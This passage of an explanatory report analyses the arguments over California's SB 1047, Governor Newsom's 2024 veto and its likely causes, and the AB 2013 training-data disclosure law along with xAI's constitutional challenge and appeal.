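### Would the bill have caught start-ups?

Wiener said the bill did not cover start-ups because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely exceed that figure, citing the many that had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted only the computing used to train a single model, and a company can also spend the money it raises on salaries, offices and several smaller models.

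The firm's argument about fine-tuning was stronger. Until the August amendments, the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so smaller companies could have crossed the threshold as computing got cheaper.

In its letter, a16z claimed that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Their developers had trained all three from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations, which Wiener said no publicly released model had reached.

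The letter also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the final text, a small company that adapted someone else's model would have had no developer duties.

The risk to start-ups was indirect. If the attorney general had won a court order shutting down a large model, every company that had built a product on it could have lost access to it.

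### Would open-weight releases have ended?

Critics called the bill's shutdown requirement a "kill switch". If it had covered downloaded copies of a model, it would have amounted to a ban on open weights. Wiener said he had never intended this and had amended the bill to make that clear. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the July wording exempted modified versions outside the developer's control, but not the original model. The final text exempted both, so the bill would not have banned open-weight releases.

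The second argument was about liability, and the amendments did not fully address it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that work on open software and AI, made this argument more calmly than most. They praised CalCompute and offered to help improve the bill. But they pointed out that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and they thought an AI developer would find it just as hard to vouch for what other people's modified versions of its model might do.

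They wrote a week before the bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Even the easier standard left a company like Meta unsure what its duty was for a model that anyone could retrain. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had founded, also opposed the bill on behalf of developers of open models.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that Meta might stop releasing its weights, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train their own models without their cheapest option. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the bill would encourage large developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the people who built on their models.

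Lessig co-founded Creative Commons and has campaigned for free culture for decades. Contrary to the critics, he argued that safety rules would make open models more popular, because developers who built on them would be less likely to cause harm or face liability for it (Lessig, 2024).

That is a good reason for start-ups to want tested models, but a weaker reason for Meta to supply them, since Meta would have carried much of the legal risk and charged nothing for the weights. How Meta would have weighed this is unknown. The bill would probably have made some companies more reluctant to release their largest models, but the claim that it would have ended open-weight AI was an exaggeration.

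### Does national security belong to Washington?

OpenAI argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It said that states hiring their own specialists would compete with those agencies for a small pool of talent. It also argued that the federal government is the main regulator of the telephone and the internet, and should regulate AI in the same way.

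The text of SB 1047 partly supports this argument. Weapons of mass destruction came first in its list of critical harms, and a state attorney general would have had to decide whether a developer's precautions against them were adequate. Federal officials know far more about such weapons, and much of what they know is classified.

SB 1047 would have required companies to take precautions with a commercial product, as state laws often do. California already has a criminal law against weapons of mass destruction. The bill did not regulate the military, intelligence or exports, and it would not have stopped Congress from passing a stronger or different law.

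However, Congress had not passed such a law. In its letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. The company said one gave congressional backing to the new U.S. AI Safety Institute and the others dealt with research resources and education. None of them, as described, would have required developers to do any testing.

The letter, like CalChamber's, also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal that order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Preferring federal regulation was reasonable in August 2024, but in practice it meant relying on voluntary commitments.

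### What the polls asked

Both sides cited polls as evidence that the public agreed with them. In CalChamber's poll, 28 percent supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. Three California polls by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, found support of about 59 percent in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent in late August.

| Who commissioned the poll | Words from the question | Support |
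|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | "orders from state bureaucrats" | 28% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | "did not take appropriate precautions" | About 70% |
| Center for AI Safety, whose sister group co-sponsored the bill | "must add reasonable safeguards" | 77% |
| Economic Security Project, which also co-sponsored it | "creating biological weapons" | 78% |

The first three groups surveyed Californians, and the fourth surveyed registered voters across the country.

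Few people follow state technology bills closely, so many respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond the question's description of it. CalChamber told them, without mentioning any danger from AI, that the bill would create a new agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small start-ups could owe "tens of millions of dollars in fines", and that companies might leave the state.

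The claim about fines for small startups was especially exaggerated. Even at the final text's highest rate, 30 percent of computing cost, a company would have had to use about $67 million of computing on one model to face a $20 million fine, and most people would not call such a company a small startup.

The supporters' questions were more accurate but also one-sided. They mentioned catastrophic harm and called the precautions reasonable or appropriate, but left out compliance costs and open-weight models. Majority support for reasonable precautions against catastrophe is unsurprising. The Economic Security Project did mention in its question that the bill could have "national impacts", but not whether these would be good or bad.

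These polls show that Californians liked the idea of safety testing but not the idea of bureaucrats fining small companies. None measured opinion after people had heard the arguments on both sides.

### What lobbying records can show

California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their lobbying spending to the Secretary of State every quarter and to list the bills they tried to influence, but not to say how much they spent on each. In 2024 Google was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay news publishers, so readers cannot tell from its quarterly total how much it spent against SB 1047.

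Trade associations file lobbying reports under their own names, which makes it hard to tell how much of their lobbying a particular member paid for. The reports also do not have to list meetings with legislators or the governor's staff, so a company can comply with the law without revealing whom its lobbyists met, how often, or what they said about SB 1047.

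## Why Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one day before his deadline. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Wiener that the danger was real and that California could act on it. He objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. Many of the bill's supporters did not believe this was his real reason, and his other statements and decisions give some grounds for doubt.

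### The argument in the message

Newsom made five points, in this order:

1. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he took the job of regulating them seriously.
2. The key question was whether a law should pick out models by their cost and computing power or by the risks they actually pose.
3. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or worse.
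4. The bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.
5. Regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and keep pace with the technology.

Newsom also conceded that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. This rejected the main argument of OpenAI and Representative Zoe Lofgren, who wanted to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government. Lofgren praised the veto anyway, repeating in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*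 (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level.

*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, attributes the company count to a Forbes list. The count shows how much California stood to lose if the bill did damage, but not whether it would have done any. The three groups, which had sponsored SB 1047, used the same count to argue that the veto was a setback for responsible AI worldwide.

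### Would a wider law have been better?

Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which gives it some of the large model's abilities at much lower cost. He could also have argued that the bill did not let the state lower the $100 million minimum, so regulating cheaper models would have required a new law.

The bill's omission of small models was a reason to widen it or pass a second law, but a weak reason to veto it, because the veto did nothing to regulate small models and left large ones unregulated too. The "false sense of security" could justify the veto if passing the bill would have made lawmakers complacent. Newsom offered no evidence that it would, and the same worry applies to any partial law, including the AI bills he signed that month.

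On September 17, Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, and expressed concern about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as Fortune (2024) reported. Covering smaller models would have made any such effect worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes as thezvi and supported the bill, argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a more comprehensive version. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Her praise was at odds with the complaint he had just made that the bill left small models alone.

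The strongest evidence of Newsom's views on this came a year later, when he signed SB 53. That law also singles out frontier models by computing power and places its heaviest duties only on the largest companies. He could argue that a crude threshold does less harm in SB 53 because the law requires less of developers, but he can hardly have thought that regulating only the largest developers was unacceptable in itself.

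### Regulating uses or regulating models

Newsom's point about deployment applies, for example, to a small model that helps run an electrical grid and a very large one that answers customer-service questions. SB 1047 would have covered only the large one. But the duty to take precautions would have fallen on the model's developer, not on the company using it for customer service, because somebody else could ask the same model for help with a weapon.

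Rules about deployment suit harms that depend on the setting, such as a hospital relying on a bad diagnosis. Unlike a terrorist, the hospital is known to regulators and has reason to obey them. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the bill drew on anonymous supporters, asked whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations if it adapted a downloaded model.

Other risks arise before deployment. A thief can steal a model's weights, and a model can behave dangerously while its developer is still using it internally. SB 1047 would have required security measures before training and a risk assessment before most internal use. A rule that took effect at deployment would have come too late to prevent either problem, though California could have adopted both kinds of rule.

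Regulating uses could also burden far more companies, since it would reach businesses that adopt AI as well as the few that train frontier models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, warned against this approach after the veto. Mowshowitz quotes him citing a Newsom executive order that requires companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

### How much evidence is enough?

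Newsom never explained what he meant by an "empirical trajectory analysis". Presumably he wanted researchers to measure how quickly AI capabilities were growing and estimate where that would lead. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure as examples of the right approach.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. By his summary, the governor's complaint was that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed these criticisms while he could still amend the text. He told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office during the legislative process.

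Nobody can have direct evidence of a catastrophe that has never happened, and Newsom had just agreed that California should not wait for one. The next best evidence comes from tests, incidents and near misses, which SB 1047 would have required developers to record or report. But the science of testing was young, as Anthropic had also argued that summer, and a law can require companies to run tests that turn out to measure the wrong things.

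Newsom would have had a better case if he had argued only for delay. A governor cannot amend a bill, and signing this one would have created a new board and fixed a dollar threshold while the technology was changing quickly. No existing model had reached that threshold, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*, so waiting a year might have done little harm. Developers also remained subject to ordinary negligence law after the veto, according to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024).

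But negligence law mostly works after the injury. Until then, companies decide for themselves how much care is enough, which is why Kohler and Klaus wanted a mandatory minimum of transparency and diligence. Some experts also expected models to cross the $100 million threshold within a year. Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble". Nothing on the scale of the bill's critical harms happened before Newsom signed SB 53, but that doesn't show the risk was worth taking.

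### The AI bills he signed

Newsom's office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) lists 18, perhaps because two share a description.

| Subject | Bills | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Labels on AI-altered political advertisements; limits on deceptive election content |
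| Sexual images | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 | Criminal laws on AI-generated child pornography and sexual deepfakes; a way to report fakes on social media |
| Voices and likenesses | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Limits on digital replicas of performers and of dead people |
| Disclosure by developers | AB 2013, SB 942 | Training-data summaries; tools for identifying AI-generated content |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Disclosure of AI-written messages to patients; rules for insurers that use AI to review care |
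| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 | AI literacy in the curriculum; a working group on AI in education |
| Definitions and privacy | AB 1008, AB 2885 | Privacy law extends to personal information stored in AI systems; one legal definition of AI |
| State government | SB 896 | Risk analysis for critical infrastructure; disclosure when the state uses AI to communicate |

Most of these laws deal with a particular use or a known harm, which fits the preference Newsom expressed in the veto message. The training-data law, AB 2013, is an exception because it applies to most uses. Only SB 896 deals with catastrophes, and it assigns that work to the state's Office of Emergency Services. None of the 18 requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

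### Did he veto it on the merits?

Newsom's spokesman Izzy Gardon told CalMatters (2024) that the governor decides "solely on the merits of each bill". Newsom had voiced some of his doubts before the veto. When reporters asked him about Wiener's bill in May, he said lawmakers had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it, according to KQED. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he said at Dreamforce that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that some other AI bills were "more surgical". He had already shown his fear of overregulation by twice vetoing bills that required human operators in self-driving trucks.

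It is harder to believe that his complaint about small models was a main reason for the veto. The complaint does not appear in reports of his Dreamforce remarks, his office did not raise it with Wiener while the bill could still change, and SB 53 does not fix the problem. He more likely thought that the bill might hurt innovation and that the evidence for its benefits was thin. Those are also objections to the bill's merits, but their emphasis differs from that of the complaint about small models.

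### Pressure from the industry

Newsom said of SB 1047 that "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Opponents had good access to him. According to Transformer's opinion article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Andreessen Horowitz hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist, and Ron Conway, an investor close to Newsom, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway was one of several technology executives and investors who each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive who interviewed Newsom at Dreamforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child.

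Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, said its failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". But Newsom sometimes defied that industry. The same month, he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, even though Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, two of the trade associations that had fought SB 1047, opposed it.

Supporters of SB 1047 also lobbied Newsom's office, with help from Hollywood celebrities. Showing that industry pressure changed the outcome would require evidence that Newsom had been inclined to sign the bill. White and Korte (2024) suggest the opposite in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, calling the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

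### Pelosi and the other Democrats

Pelosi is close to Newsom, and she praised him less than an hour after the veto. White and Korte reported that many people saw her opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener before he ran against her daughter for her seat in Congress. Pelosi denied it, telling KQED that her position "has nothing to do with elections".

Lofgren urged state lawmakers to reject the bill. In their August letter to Newsom, she and her seven colleagues called the methods for managing AI risk "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Newsom used nearly the same phrase about AI itself, and his demand for evidence resembled theirs.

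But he rejected the argument for leaving AI to Washington, and his complaint about small models was the opposite of Pelosi's concern for small entrepreneurs. If these Democrats influenced him, it may have been mostly by giving him political cover, since a Democratic governor can more comfortably veto a Democratic senator's bill after the former House speaker has called it ill informed.

### The state's dependence on technology

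California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and technology booms and busts cause large swings in its revenue. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind those swings. At Dreamforce, Newsom said that California dominated AI and that he did not want to lose that.

Investors did not seem to think that the bill threatened the industry much. After Newsom's remarks on September 17, the bill's chances of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the prediction market Polymarket, but Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in major AI-related stocks that day or on the Monday after the veto. If SB 1047 had been a serious threat to AI development, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia should have risen. Other news also moves stocks, so this is a rough test of what investors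 expected, and it doesn't show what Newsom feared.

The state's dependence on technology also did not stop Newsom from signing SB 53. In *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, Walters (2026) writes that California relies on the proceeds of AI stocks even as its politicians try to get tougher on the industry.

### National ambitions

Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors would be frightening for anyone planning to run for president within four to eight years. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee in September 2024, so Newsom had little immediate reason to plan a run.

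Signing the bill would also have pleased more voters than it upset. The AI Policy Institute worked with Ball on a more neutral poll that gave arguments from both sides. In that poll, 62 percent of Californians supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. A veto would have served Newsom's ambitions only if donors mattered more to him than voters did, which is possible because few voters were following the issue closely.

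By late 2026, Newsom's political ambitions seemed to favor regulation. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) called him a presumptive presidential candidate who was "getting louder on AI". Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026) reported that in November he proposed putting independent monitors inside AI laboratories and giving the state "emergency brakes" to shut down dangerous models. Two weeks later, Common Dreams' *'Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!'* (2026) reported that he might give AI leaders a role in shaping regulations. Ambition is a weak explanation for any of these decisions if it can explain the veto, the tougher plan and the outreach to executives alike.

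The most likely explanation is that Newsom believed the bill could damage an industry he admired and the state needed, and that people he knew well strengthened that belief. Their influence is hard to separate from the merits of the arguments against the bill, because the people who pressured him also made those arguments.

### Why the legislature did not override him

To override the veto, SB 1047's supporters would have needed six more votes in the Assembly. Democrats held 62 seats there, eight more than an override required, but they would have had to vote against their own governor.

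California's legislature almost never overrides a veto. Of the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024, 170 had passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote, according to CalMatters, but the legislature had not overridden any governor since 1979. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, said that a governor who loses an override tends to veto more bills, especially bills by members who voted against him. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, said that some legislators are happy to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to.

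California's Legislature does not have to vote on a veto, as Capitol Weekly explains. Wiener thought legislators should occasionally override governors, but he told CalMatters that in Sacramento "veto overrides just don't happen".

### The working group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three academics and policy experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He asked them to start by analyzing what frontier models could do, how that was changing, and what risks the models posed. He said SB 1047 lacked this kind of analysis. He did not say what the guardrails would look like or when they would take effect.

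Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters because she had campaigned against it and had her own AI start-up. Olle said it was ironic to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of designing safeguards. Li answered that it would be ironic to leave out the experts building AI. She added that if her start-up was a conflict of interest, so was the much larger role that Big Tech's leaders already had in policy.

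The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on its recommendations, on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

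## The training-data disclosure law and xAI's lawsuit

On September 28, 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's bill on AI training data. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a document about their training data on their websites. It doesn't ban any kind of data or require tests. xAI still challenged it on constitutional grounds, although the company's founder, Elon Musk, had endorsed SB 1047, which was much more demanding.

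### What developers must post

AB 2013 applies to developers of any size that offer a generative AI system to Californians, even for free. It has no exemption for open-weight models, as the newsletter Popular AI explained in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A company that substantially modifies someone else's system also counts as a developer. A start-up that spent too little on fine-tuning another company's model to have duties under SB 1047 would probably have to publish a training-data summary under AB 2013 if it offered the result to the public.

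The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets before releasing the system, and again before any update that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. The summary has to cover twelve topics, which a federal judge listed in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces at length:

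1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
7. Whether they include personal information.
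8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why.
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

Six of the topics begin with "whether", so a developer might answer much of the list with a yes or no. The law does not specify whether that is enough, and it does not expressly require a list of individual works. An illustrator might learn from a summary which source to check and for which years, but not whether that source included a particular drawing.

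The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and national security systems available only to a federal entity.

### How the bill lost its detail

Irwin wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The Assembly's privacy committee similarly reasoned that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data went into a product.

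Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford (2026) traced the bill through the legislature in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Early revisions expanded the January 2024 text to cover personal information, consumer information, dataset statistics and any modifications to the data. The committee also defended requiring disclosure of synthetic data, citing bias and "model collapse", the deterioration that can follow when models train on other models' output. It considered the whole list a modest burden.

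The bill's opponents disagreed. Shen and colleagues do not name them, but they do record their objections and what the legislature changed in response.

| Stage | Objections | Changes that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly committees | Technical feasibility, vague definitions, weak protection for trade secrets | A narrower definition of AI; "a high-level summary" instead of "a description" |
| Assembly floor | Harm to competition; the list of topics was open-ended | General ranges for the number of data points; more exemptions, including aircraft systems |
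| Senate Judiciary Committee | No distinction between high-risk and other systems; "artificial intelligence system or service" was too broad | Generative AI only; a duty focused on the original developer |

The enacted definition of a developer still includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, although Shen and colleagues say the last change restricted the duty to a system's original developer.

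The California Labor Federation backed the bill because employers might use AI to judge workers and job applicants. Limiting the bill to generative AI probably removed much of what the federation had wanted, because software that only scores applicants does not generate content.

The opponents did not get every change they wanted. The summary must still cover the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, and the law still applies to low-risk systems. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for not distinguishing between low-risk and high-risk systems, but he may not have minded here because posting a summary is a light duty.

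### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues favor data transparency but think laws such as AB 2013 rest on three fallacies, each of which comes from overlooking a gap between publishing information and achieving something with it.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's goals and the information needed to achieve them. AB 2013 requires descriptions of training data. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their name and likeness needs to be able to ask about that item and get a yes or no answer. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current policy requires it. An auditor who wants to check whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that would not show whether the model is biased, because a developer can correct for lopsided data during training, for example by giving more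 weight to minority views.

AB 412, a more specific California bill, would be much harder to follow. The bill, which lawmakers were considering for a second year in June 2026, would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that this information often does not exist. Copyright begins when somebody creates a work, without registration, so a developer that copies millions of web pages has no complete list of owners to consult.

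The enforcement gap concerns whether anyone makes companies publish, and whether what they publish is true. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues consider them a warning. In a 1994 random sample, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the agency and the Department of Agriculture still gave up random checks.

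AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The state Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures, so it does not seem to see the law as purely symbolic.

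Private suits are unlikely to do much more. A novelist, for example, would have to show that she lost money because a developer failed to make a required disclosure, not because it trained on her novel. Even then, she could win only restitution or a court order.

A developer may also have good reason to disclose little. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the summaries could give copyright plaintiffs information they have been fighting to obtain in court. A company might therefore choose to risk a small penalty for a poor summary rather than a large copyright judgment.

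False or incomplete summaries are hard to detect because outsiders usually cannot tell from a model's answers what data it trained on. Courts have trouble with this too. In September 2026, Meta, the defendant in a copyright case, identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

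Even accurate and complete summaries might change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Most consumers will not read them, and those who do may find no better alternative, since developers typically train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also comply in ways that tell people very little. After the United States required food makers to disclose sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting an allergen was less likely to get a company into trouble than omitting one.

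Shen and colleagues propose giving one agency clear responsibility and enough staff, requiring a standard format, and writing the disclosures for journalists, researchers and others who can interpret them. These changes would help with enforcement and impact, but the illustrator still could not learn from a standard form whether a model had been trained on her drawing.

### What the companies published

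OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted some information about their training data when Shen and colleagues checked in early 2026. OpenAI's short document groups its training data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. It says that the datasets "may include" material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and that some contain personal or aggregate consumer information. The "may include" wording is too broad to show which services were trained on protected material.

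Anthropic gave the most detail, trying to address every topic on the list and partly explaining how it acquires and processes data. At least one frontier developer was therefore able to answer the list. But Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models.

### Why the judge refused to block the law

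xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It also published a limited summary at the end of December, "as a precaution". The company wanted the court to declare AB 2013 unconstitutional and permanently bar the state from enforcing it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

A final judgment could take years, so on January 16 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend enforcement against it in the meantime. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026, though Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) and Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) both date the ruling to March 5.

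#### Taking trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection extends to trade secrets. xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them were trade secrets. It said it protected them with confidentiality agreements and let employees see only the datasets they needed. It argued that California would destroy the secrets' value by making it publish them, and would pay it nothing.

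xAI added that it had begun this work in early 2023, before anyone introduced the bill, and so could not have expected to lose the secrets. It also objected that developers could not mark anything as confidential. That is a real weakness in the law, since even SB 1047 allowed redactions for trade secrets.

Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but he criticized xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*). xAI had explained why AI companies value their data but had not established which of its own secrets the law would expose.

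Courts can keep evidence confidential, so a company in this position can describe a secret to the court without giving it away in a public filing. In its own motion, xAI cited a protective order over training data in a copyright case against OpenAI.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies:

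- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test when courts apply it, according to Lawfare.

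xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that standard to a state law making social media companies report on their content moderation. It also argued that California was trying to influence Grok's opinions, quoting a phrase from a legislative analysis about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal pointed out that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator or the text of the law.

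The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Somebody with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data, which he did not consider a political matter. He applied the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used the *Zauderer* standard outside cases about misleading advertising, but he suggested that the law might meet that standard too.

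xAI argued that consumers care about how well a model performs, not what went into it. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. But he left xAI room to prove later that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded more than it needed to.

He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim but not a likelihood. MLex's early report, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), made the ruling sound more encouraging for xAI than it was by quoting "distinct possibility" without the sentence that followed.

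#### Vagueness

xAI's third claim was that it could not tell what the law required. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". A dataset might be a single website or the whole public internet, and xAI said it had no way of knowing whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

This is a reasonable complaint, but the legislature had adopted "high-level summary" to satisfy industry opponents of the bill, who were worried about trade secrets and feasibility. The phrase later became part of the constitutional case against the law.

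Bernal thought that the list of topics made the phrase clear enough, and he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. He was less sure whether the law covers datasets that a company considered and rejected, because one part refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development", which could include them. He said he would need more evidence to decide what the legislature had meant.

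### What could a rival learn?

The trade-secret argument is most convincing when a developer has found a valuable source that its competitors have missed. xAI's motion used legal data as an example. Many developers would collect decisions from court websites, but one might also assemble briefs on common legal questions. If that developer had licensed the briefs from a small publisher and named the publisher in its summary, a rival could ask for the same deal without the months of searching the first developer might have needed.

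Other entries would reveal less. The size of a dataset can help outsiders estimate how much computing a developer used, as Shen and colleagues note, although general ranges make the estimate rough. The date a company first used a dataset might show how long a model took to build. The company's reasons for cleaning the data could hint at what it thought was wrong with it.

xAI exaggerates when it claims that competitors could use its disclosures under AB 2013 to "replicate" its models. Two companies with identical lists of sources could build very different systems, depending on how much of each source they used, what they filtered out and how they trained on the rest. AB 2013 does not expressly require developers to disclose the proportions, and it does not require them to disclose the filtering software or the data itself. Even after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its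 R1 model, outsiders knew little about which data had made it so good at mathematics and coding.

How much xAI could lose depends on how specific its summary must be. A developer might satisfy the law's requirement to disclose "sources or owners" with a phrase such as "licensed data from third parties", which would reveal little that is secret. xAI said that the limited summary it had already published "does not reveal its trade secrets", and that it was suing because California might find the summary insufficient.

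One brief supporting the state argues that xAI has complied "without apparent harm to its business" (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). But xAI's summary names only broad groups of data, so its experience is little evidence of what would happen if the state required it to name every supplier. That requirement would be more useful to artists and researchers, but it would also give xAI a much better case.

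### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on March 17, 2026, according to the case timeline in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Bonta answered on July 15 that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

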